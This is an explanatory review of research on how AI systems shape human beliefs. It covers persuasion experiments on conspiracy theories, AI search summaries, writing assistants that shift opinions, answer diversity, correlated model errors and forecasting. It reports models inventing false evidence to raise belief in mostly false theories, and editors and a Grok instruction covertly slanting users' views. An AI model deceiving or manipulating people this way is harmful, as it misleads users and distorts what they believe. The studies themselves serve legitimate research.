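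### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Political positions are rarely true or false, so experiments that use them can't show whether truth gives a persuader an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with conspiracy theories. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. Fact-checking software classed 91% of the theories as false.

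The table shows how many points belief moved in the direction the AI was arguing for.

| AI system | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

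In every row except the third, the AI systems were allowed to invent evidence, and on average they were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth. The largest changes, however, were more common when they argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for a theory more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it.

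The instruction to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds and left the fall about the same. The rise shrank partly because GPT-4o didn't try to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In many of these, it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points across that 15%. Since the overall average was a rise of 4.6 points, belief must have risen by about 8 points in the other conversations, compared with 11.9 points for the standard version. By this rough calculation, weaker persuasion in those other conversations explains a little more than half of the reduction, and the conversations where GPT-4o didn't try to promote the theory explain the rest.

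The remaining 8 points show that an AI can mislead people with mostly true statements. An AI defending a theory about the sleeping pill could truthfully describe three times other drug companies hid side effects. A fact-checker would pass each sentence, although none is evidence about this pill. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose substantially in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Many of the tools that Forethought describes would miss this problem because they would check claims one at a time.

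Unlike the other three systems in the final experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its supporting claims in these conversations were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Since participants couldn't reliably tell true claims from false ones, the developers' decisions made more difference than the participants' judgement. Those decisions can change with each new model, so the ranking may not last.

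People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. Frequent users may have learned to be wary, or people who were already wary may have become frequent users for other reasons. In the experiments with GPT-4o, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted their theory, and with the safeguards removed, their trust in it also rose more when it did so. A pooled analysis of all four experiments found the reverse for both ratings and trust, so it is unclear which kind of AI people would prefer to use again.

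### Private belief and public posts

In the final experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share willing to publish a supporting post rose by only about 9 points, a change that may be due to chance. Private belief in the theory, measured on a separate scale, had risen by more than 20 points.

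This matters for the models of feedback, in which the AI learns people's beliefs exactly. If people keep a doubtful new belief to themselves, less of it will reach the text that developers use to train the next model. Ana and Ben's AI would then repeat fewer of its own mistakes than the equations predict. However, people may hold back because supporting a conspiracy theory in public is embarrassing, a reason that wouldn't apply to a mistaken belief about a sleeping pill. The researchers also measured only what people said they would share, because they thought it would be unethical to get anyone to spread the theories.

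### Correcting what the AI said

Before the study ended, Costello and colleagues corrected everyone they had misled. Participants first read a notice saying that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood it. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. With the standard version of GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

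So the new beliefs could be weakened, but the challenge came under very favourable conditions. It followed within minutes, before the participants could repeat the theory to friends or connect it with other beliefs. The second AI also knew exactly what the first had said and what its instructions were, whereas a doctor correcting a patient's mistaken idea would not know the equivalent. Because everyone received both the notice and the conversation, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Learning that someone has deliberately misled you is a strong reason to doubt what they said, even without a counterargument.

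The experiment didn't test the defences that Nguyen and Begby describe, either. The instructions told the first AI to argue like a confident expert and to persist. As Costello and colleagues describe them, they didn't tell it to warn people in advance, the way a cult leader would, that a correction would come and that they shouldn't trust it. The second AI also had no reason to defend the first one's claims, and it would have been less useful for correcting a mistake that both had learned from the same web pages.

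### When little is known yet

Chatbots may be good at rebutting old conspiracy theories because other people have spent decades collecting the evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that removed most of this advantage. The first, with 472 participants, ran 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. The second, with 1,042, ran 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants already held a conspiratorial view of the event.

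People who discussed the event with the AI ended up believing their theory less than people who discussed an unrelated topic with it, by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. They also believed it less than people who read a list of the known facts, by 5.6 and 6.5 points respectively. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally.

Almost nothing was public about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so the AI used less evidence and reasoning in conversations about the attack than in those about older theories. It more often urged caution, asked open questions and recommended reliable sources. Recognising what the available information can't settle is closer to good judgement than to breadth of knowledge. The AI didn't increase trust in the official explanation of the attack, perhaps because officials hadn't yet offered a clear one.

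The later effects were mixed. People who had talked to the AI about the first attempt on Trump's life were less likely to think that the truth about the second attempt, two months later, would stay hidden. But Costello and colleagues found that the conversations in the Kirk experiment made no detectable difference to what participants believed about a later attack on a church in Michigan. The same participants did score about 3 points lower on a general measure of belief in conspiracies, though this result was barely statistically significant.

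### Reading a summary instead of the links

Most people who consult an aggregator want an answer, and it can influence them even though it hasn't been instructed to persuade them. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results pages about four disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary emphasising benefits, some had one emphasising harms, and some had no summary.

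People's attitudes moved towards the summary they saw by about a quarter of a standard deviation, whether it covered benefits or harms. Someone in the middle of the group that read about benefits would have been at about the 60th percentile of the group that saw no summary. Only the summaries about harms clearly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, though the difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle. Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic.

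Xu and colleagues wrote slanted summaries to measure the effect of the slant. A balanced summary might move people's views less, or move them towards the middle. The experiment shows that an unnoticed slant would affect what people believe, but it doesn't show how often real summaries are slanted.

Outside the laboratory, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found in a panel's browsing records that users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They very rarely clicked on the sources cited in the summary. The study did not assign summaries at random, so some of the gap may exist because Google shows them for questions that need only a short answer.

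People may learn something from doing their own searches that they don't learn from a summary. *Althea* (2026), a paper on an AI system for checking claims, compared two groups that judged claims with a chatbot's help, participants who did their own web searches, and a control group. On a second test, the chatbot groups' accuracy had fallen to about 58%, compared with 77% for the searchers and 49% for the control group. The searchers were both the most accurate and the most confident.

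This is the outcome Hila feared, in which easy answers stop people from learning how to check. But one task is weak evidence, and other research is more favourable to chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. People may learn facts equally well from chatbots and from searching, but still learn more about judging sources when they search for themselves.

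### Writing with an assistant

An AI system can also influence people while helping them express their own views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their opinions on political propositions. An AI then wrote a paragraph for each, based on the participant's rating, bullet points or full text, and participants could edit it until it reflected what they thought. They edited 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways.

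Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed in their simulations that people who use an AI editor accept everything it writes. On this evidence, that is nearly right. Some of the writers presumably left the paragraph unchanged because it said what they meant. Others were paid participants writing about an issue a researcher had picked, and they might take more care with a post their friends would see. Tsirtsis and colleagues also assumed that readers take edited text as the writer's sincere opinion. According to the paper's title, AI assistance distorted how readers saw the writers and their opinions, so readers can't have fully allowed for it.

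The writers' own opinions can change too. Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which biased suggestions from a writing assistant shifted users' attitudes towards the AI's position. *Reactive Writers* (2026) looked at how this might happen, using interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often read the AI's suggestions before they had worked out what they thought, and then developed the ideas in those suggestions. They felt in full control because they could always change the text, and they did not notice the influence.

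People who argued with an AI about conspiracy theories knew that it was making a case and could look for flaws in it. A person choosing between suggested sentences, by contrast, judges whether each one sounds right and may never ask what a different assistant would have suggested. Correcting the resulting opinion would also be harder, because the writer remembers it as her own and doesn't trace it to a source she could stop trusting.

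### AI as a go-between

AI can also help people discuss politics without pushing either side. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested rewordings, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents express and advocate their views. Neither changed their position on the policy.

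In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to draft a statement for a small group to endorse, based on all its members' opinions. Members criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and their views tended to move closer together.

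Unlike the writers of a chatbot's training text, these groups knew who their members were, could object to the draft, and could decide whether to adopt it, so the final statement came much closer to a group belief in Gilbert's sense. Convergence is harder to evaluate. If the members brought different evidence and used all of it, their shared view should be more accurate than their separate ones. But if they converged because the draft was well written, the group lost some of its disagreement without gaining anything in return. Policy questions seldom have a known answer to check the shared view against.

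### Repetition, rivals and time

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot came closest to testing a feedback loop with people, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). In one of their tasks, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, and leaned slightly towards sad. An AI trained on these judgements exaggerated the bias. New participants who repeatedly saw the AI's answers then became more biased. The effect was stronger than when people saw other people's answers, and participants often underestimated the AI's influence. The experiment shows a bias growing as it passes from people to a machine and back, though a quick judgement about faces is unlike a belief about a medicine, which people can investigate and discuss.

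The best evidence on beliefs concerns how fast the effect of a single conversation fades. In the levers study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their later experiments, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the same political positions again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

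The fading seems to slow down. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, about 0.01% of it would be left after ten months, but roughly a seventh remained. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that most people quickly move back towards their earlier views while part of the change lasts.

Effects on behaviour may not last as long. In a fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to AI raised donations by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

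One conversation therefore does little to entrench a view, but people who use chatbots regularly may have hundreds. Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation about the same issue every month, each adds 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated change survives until the next one. The total change would be 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and would level off at about 16.7. If the conversations were weekly and 80% survived from one to the next, the total would level off at 50 points. A change that large is hard to believe, because people probably respond less to arguments they have already heard. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

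The arithmetic also leaves out opposing arguments, and in most of these experiments participants hear from only one persuader. If two equally good AI systems argued opposite sides equally often, their effects might cancel, and what people believed would depend more on which system they used. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point that campaigns differ much more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive each message is. A company with many chatbot users could have more influence with mediocre arguments than a rival with excellent arguments and few users.

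None of these experiments was designed to produce an entrenched view. A direct test would have to run for months, with AI systems on both sides, and then give participants evidence from neither side. For a belief about the sleeping pill, that evidence could be the results of participants' own memory tests.

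## Measurements of AI answers and real use

Peterson's model of knowledge collapse assumes that AI answers leave out rare ideas, and the value of asking a second chatbot depends on whether it repeats the first one's mistakes. Researchers can check for both omissions and shared mistakes by asking many models the same questions and comparing the answers. Finding out how those answers affect people outside an experiment is harder, and there is less evidence about it.

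### Counting the claims in AI answers

In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues measured epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in a set of answers. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, some from OpenAI and the rest from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which anyone can download. The 155 topics included democracy, nuclear weapons, and historical events and public figures from 12 countries.

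For each topic, every model received the same 200 requests, such as one for an essay. The models answered once from what they had learned in training and once with retrieved web pages. Another language model split the resulting 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. A program then grouped claims that implied each other, so "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" would count as one claim.

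A simple count of the groups would treat a claim that appears once like a claim that appears in every answer. Wright and colleagues instead used a measure that ecologists apply to species:

diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is a claim's share of all the claims made. The negative sum is the entropy of the shares, and the exponential of the entropy is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. The table gives the result for a chatbot that makes only four distinct claims about a sleeping pill.

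| Shares of the four claims | Diversity |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.6 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.2 |

Sample size also matters, because a larger sample turns up more of the rare claims. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated each sample's coverage, the chance that the next claim would be one they had already seen. If 100 of 1,000 claims appear only once, coverage is about 90%. They reduced the models' samples to equal coverage before comparing them.

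The baseline was up to 40 pages that Google returned for a search of the topic's name. Average diversity scores were about 940 for models answering from memory, about 1,600 for models using retrieval, and 3,110 for the web pages. The best system, GPT-5, scored 2,621, so the web pages were 18.7% more diverse than its answers. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages had lower coverage than the models' answers and so missed more of the rare claims.

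Newer versions were generally more diverse than older ones in every family except Qwen, and diversity increased most in GPT-5 and Gemma 3. Peterson's assumption therefore still holds for these systems when the alternative is reading many web pages, but it was becoming less accurate. The comparison is also with what many readers would find collectively, so a person who used to read only the first search result might meet more claims in one long AI answer.

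Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones. When answering from memory, small models scored about 1,130, medium ones 910 and large ones 720. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. But their measure doesn't check whether claims are true, so a small model that invents three different birthplaces for a politician adds three claims to its score. The researchers accept that diversity has to be considered alongside accuracy. Invented claims are less likely to explain the rise in diversity over time, unless newer models make up more than older ones did.

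Retrieval added the most diversity for general topics and for topics about a few countries, including the United States, India and France. Wright and colleagues searched from the US, and retrieval added more diversity for countries with more diverse search results (a correlation of 0.73). They also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local languages of eight countries. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local articles significantly more for none. All the requests were in English, so asking in the local language might produce a different selection of claims.

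The benefit of retrieval depends on people continuing to write varied pages. Wright and colleagues warn that it could disappear if AI-written text fills the web. One way this could happen is that sites lose readers and so have less reason to publish. In the browsing records mentioned earlier, people clicked on a result about half as often when Google showed an AI summary. But those records don't show whether sites then publish less. To find out, researchers would have to track how much the affected sites publish and whether people stop editing Wikipedia or answering questions on forums.

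### Why another study found the answers alike

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had typed, many of them for creative writing, and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested. A program converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity between two texts is close to 1 if they mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

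When one model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the largest group of answers compared time to a river.

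A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured this by reanalysing some of the same answers. For example, an answer that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief express different ideas, but both are short, on the same subject and in the same style. Pairs like this typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison with unrelated texts suggested.

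Schaeffer and colleagues also recorded what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of the answers from 43 of the original models and in 81% of those from 15 more recent ones. Using the exponential of entropy again, the recent models' answers were as varied as about six equally common comparisons, or about two if we leave out answers that offered several metaphors. That is very little variety for 15 models. But people have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus. We can't tell whether the models are narrower than the people they learned from without human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers from online workers, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

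Rewording the request helped a little. When the prompt told the models to be a startling poet or to avoid the obvious metaphor, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

Wright's and Jiang's results can both be right. A metaphor has one main idea, while an essay about democracy contains dozens of claims. Suppose ten essays each make ten claims, nine shared by all the essays and one unique. Any two essays share 90% of their claims and would get a high similarity score from an embedding program. Yet the set contains 19 distinct claims and has a diversity of 12.6, and both numbers would be 10 if the essays were identical. Wright and colleagues would count the unique claims, whereas average similarity mostly reflects the shared ones.

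They also asked about change over time, and answers that have become more varied since 2023 can still be very similar. Finally, Wright and colleagues scored each model separately. If every developer's newest model made twice as many claims, but all the models made the same ones, each score would double and a person who consulted several models would learn no more than from consulting one.

### How often models share mistakes

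Multiple-choice tests allow a cleaner comparison of models because researchers know which answers are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. For a second set of 349 models, tested on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

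So a user who compared two of the 71 models would see them disagree in only about two-fifths of the cases where both were wrong. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

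Random choice is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, because test writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers, and two students who had never met would often choose the same one. Flaws in the test can also produce agreement, which is how *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) explained a few questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer marked wrong. Shared errors can still do harm, since real life also contains tempting mistakes, such as a widely repeated myth about food poisoning.

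Several later papers calculated the correlation between models' errors, which we can put into the formula for correlated sources. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models on questions about images. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gave 15 models questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three chatbots to forecast events.

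| Task | Correlation of errors | Answers | Independent answers they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimates, small models | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Judging answers, leading models | 0.44 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Questions about images | 0.53 to 0.67 | 17 | fewer than 3 |
| Mixed test questions | 0.46 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Forecasts | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 |

(The figure for images comes from a related calculation, not the formula itself.)

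The forecasting correlation partly results from the method. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Two forecasters who said 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had copied the other or known anything about the subject. Spiro's comparison with human forecasters, whose errors reportedly correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, may exaggerate the difference.

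Even so, the figures are far above the correlation of 0.1 that limited a crowd to ten independent sources. Asking different models is still better than asking the same one repeatedly. In the estimation task, one small model's errors on repeated attempts had a correlation of about 0.9, so 30 answers from it are worth 1.1 independent ones.

A weaker model could sometimes give a more useful second opinion than a stronger one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading judges and openly available ones. But the open judges were less accurate, and the mix of judges that gave the most independent evidence didn't always produce the best majority vote. Someone therefore has to decide how much each judge's opinion should count, as with the doctors of unequal ability.

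Chen points out that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. If the first misses questions 1 and 2, the second misses 1 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 4, all of them fail on question 1. If the third misses 2 and 3 instead, each pair still shares exactly one mistake, but each question is answered correctly by at least one model. When all the models are wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can produce a correct one.

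Chen found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, so a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably. On the mixed questions, the best of the 15 models answered 92.3% correctly, and 96.7% were answered correctly by at least one model. Picking the right model for every question could therefore have improved on the best model by 4.4 percentage points, but the programs Chen trained to do this gained almost nothing.

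*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a larger gap between how often at least one model had the right answer and how often the majority vote selected it. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If 15 independent models had each been right just 70% of the time, their majority would have been right about 95% of the time.

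Using one model to mark another's answers has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that each judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a mistake as correct whenever it would have made the same one. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

### Conversations before and after an update

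Tests of models can't measure changes in their users. Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence of their feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of 167,062 people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year, through a third-party website. They had about 740,000 conversations after removing messages that seemed to come from automated programs. If people take ideas from an AI that then learns from what they write, the ideas in their messages should become less varied, and this decline in variety should speed up when a retrained version is released.

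The researchers extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree that branches from general subjects into specific ones. Diversity is higher when two concepts picked at random from users' messages share only a general subject rather than a specific one. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Many other things changed during the year, so Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design. If the diversity score falls by 0.001 a week until an update and by 0.003 a week afterwards, a graph of the score bends on that date but has no gap. The mix of users and the topics in the news tend to change gradually, so a sharp bend on the day the website switched versions is some evidence that the switch caused it.

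On the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three updates with enough data. The trend over the whole year was less clear, as diversity in concepts about values fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When Qiu and colleagues included concepts of every kind, diversity fell in both groups. Their other measures mostly confirmed the bend at one GPT-3.5 update but gave ambiguous results for a later one.

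They also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for each person's identity, language and length of use, among other things. All six measures of diversity were lower after updates than the earlier trend would predict, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. On the main measure, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and couldn't rule out every other cause. For example, people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other. Four months of GPT-4 data are also missing. The kink design fails if something else changes abruptly at about the same time, for instance if a school term ends and students stop asking for help with essays.

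The updates could have caused the drops without a feedback loop. A new version might refuse more political questions or write longer replies, which would change what users ask about even if OpenAI hadn't trained it on anyone's recent beliefs. To distinguish these explanations, a company could randomly assign users to either a version retrained on new human text or one with similar changes in style but no new text. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run experiments of this general kind.

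### Edits that shift an opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether AI systems change the opinions in people's writing while improving the prose. They gave nine models human-written posts and sentences on 13 disputed topics, including gun control, feminism and the death penalty. They asked the models to improve each post, or turn a sentence into a post, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Five text classifiers then scored the opinion in the original and new versions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

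Tsirtsis and colleagues ignored edits that reversed the writer's position, because a user would probably reject them. The remaining edits still shifted opinions in a consistent direction. When Gemma 3 improved posts, it moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". Models from different companies had largely similar biases, so a writer who switched to another company's editor would often have their posts shifted in the same direction. The researchers think this similarity may come from overlapping training text.

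The shifts can't be explained by the models making every post sound more enthusiastic. That would account for the shifts towards "in favour", but not the one against atheism, and it should make an opponent's post more strongly opposed. Tsirtsis and colleagues could also weaken or even reverse the bias on abortion by telling the model to take a more conservative viewpoint, so the scores do reflect ideology.

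A model's stated opinions are a poor predictor of how it will edit. They correlated only moderately (0.41) with the models' editing biases. When asked directly about atheism, models gave favourable answers, but their edits made other people's posts less favourable to it. A company that tested its chatbot only with opinion questions could miss the bias in its editing tool.

### One instruction on X

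The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, adds background to a post. X had published the instructions it gives Grok, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could rebuild the feature and test it. They had Grok explain 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, five times each. Every explanation contained three claims, and another model, GPT-5.4, classified all 1,170 claims.

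For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated answers about the same post, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (margin of error about 15 points).

They then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. The third was "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for saying what you think regardless of who objects). Including this guideline increased the gap in support by about 20 points. Without it, Grok showed no statistically significant bias in either direction. None of the other three guidelines significantly increased the bias.

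The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may not have had the subject in mind. When Gemma 3 edited posts on abortion, it moved them in the opposite direction. So models may share leanings from their training text, but a sentence of instructions can matter more, and a company can quickly change that sentence for everyone who uses the feature.

The audit covered one topic and used a reconstruction of the feature, so the live version may have behaved somewhat differently. It also measured only what Grok wrote, not how readers reacted. Still, removing one instruction at a time is a stronger test than comparing two chatbots, which differ in many ways. Outsiders could run this test only because X had published the instructions.

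### From narrower answers to narrower beliefs

A society's beliefs could become more varied even if everyone used a chatbot with a narrow range of answers. Suppose ten groups in a town each know five facts about local history that nobody else knows, and a chatbot teaches everyone the same 20 of those 50 facts. If people remember what they already knew, each person knows more and the town loses nothing. If they stop passing on the other 30 facts because the chatbot seems to cover the subject, people in the town will eventually know only the 20 it teaches. The chatbot gives the same answers in both cases, so measuring those answers can't tell us which is happening.

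The WildChat dataset gives more direct evidence about users, but it records what they typed, not what they believe. A student who asks for arguments in favour of a tax may oppose it, and someone whose messages have become less varied may have started using a different chatbot for other subjects. To measure how AI changes beliefs, researchers need to know what people thought before and after they began using it.

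Spiro examined 179 questions on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. All were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Between the period before that month and the period from February 2023 onwards, the crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards the answers chatbots later gave. But those answers were partly right, and the crowd was also moving towards the truth as news came in. After allowing for this, Spiro found no clear influence of AI.

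Forecasts moved an estimated 2.3% of the way towards the chatbots' answers, but the data were compatible with anything from a small move away to a move of about 7% towards them. If the true effect was 2.3%, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The follow-up forecasts were also made only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people can have had much practice with it.

Spiro also compared the crowd's errors with chatbots' errors across five subject areas. The errors were similar before ChatGPT, which suggests that the models learned some human biases instead of introducing new ones. The similarity disappeared afterwards, which is the opposite of what would happen if people were copying chatbots. However, five subject areas are too few to support much of a conclusion.

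Metaculus forecasters are unusual. They have practice, learn how their forecasts turned out, and as a crowd were more accurate than any of the three chatbots, so they had little reason to copy the chatbots' forecasts. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar medicine has more reason to accept its answer, but seldom leaves a dated record of what they believed before asking.

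## Forecasting contests as a test of information against judgement

Forecasting websites such as Metaculus keep a dated record of what forecasters believe, which most people don't have for their own beliefs. Forecasters state a probability before anyone knows the answer, and the websites later score every forecast. Researchers can therefore give some forecasters more to read and others more training in weighing what they read, then see whose scores improve.

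Forecasting contests usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better, and contests average them over many questions. Forecasters do best by saying what they think. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says 100%.

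### Why some people forecast better than others

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored a tournament in forecasting world events. Thousands of people took part through the Good Judgment Project, answering questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. IARPA mixed the subjects, from Ebola to bond yields, so that specialised knowledge would matter as little as possible. Each year the project named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and let them work together the next year. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

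Superforecasters might find more evidence than other people, or they might make better use of the same evidence. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates these possibilities with a model introduced through a game. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The table adds the average Brier score that each kind of forecaster would get.

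| Forecaster | Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the tosses | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss (information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time (bias) | Always 36% | 0.200 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The second and fourth forecasters each forecast 0% half the time and 50% the other half. We can tell them apart only by comparing their forecasts with what happened, because only the second one's forecasts correlate with the outcome.

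For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up all the relevant evidence, including evidence that nobody has yet. The event happens if the total, Z*, is above zero. Each forecaster relies on her own reading of the evidence, Z, and the model defines

bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − information

The information score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is equivalent to omniscience. Thirty days before the questions were settled, superforecasters had almost twice as much information as untrained individuals (0.60 against 0.32) and about a quarter of the noise (0.28 against 1.02).

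The next table shows how much each change improved accuracy, as a percentage of the first group's expected Brier score. The effect of reducing noise depends on how much bias and information a forecaster has, so Satopää and colleagues averaged each change's effect over the six possible orders of the three changes.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained and trained | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
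| Trained people, alone and in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

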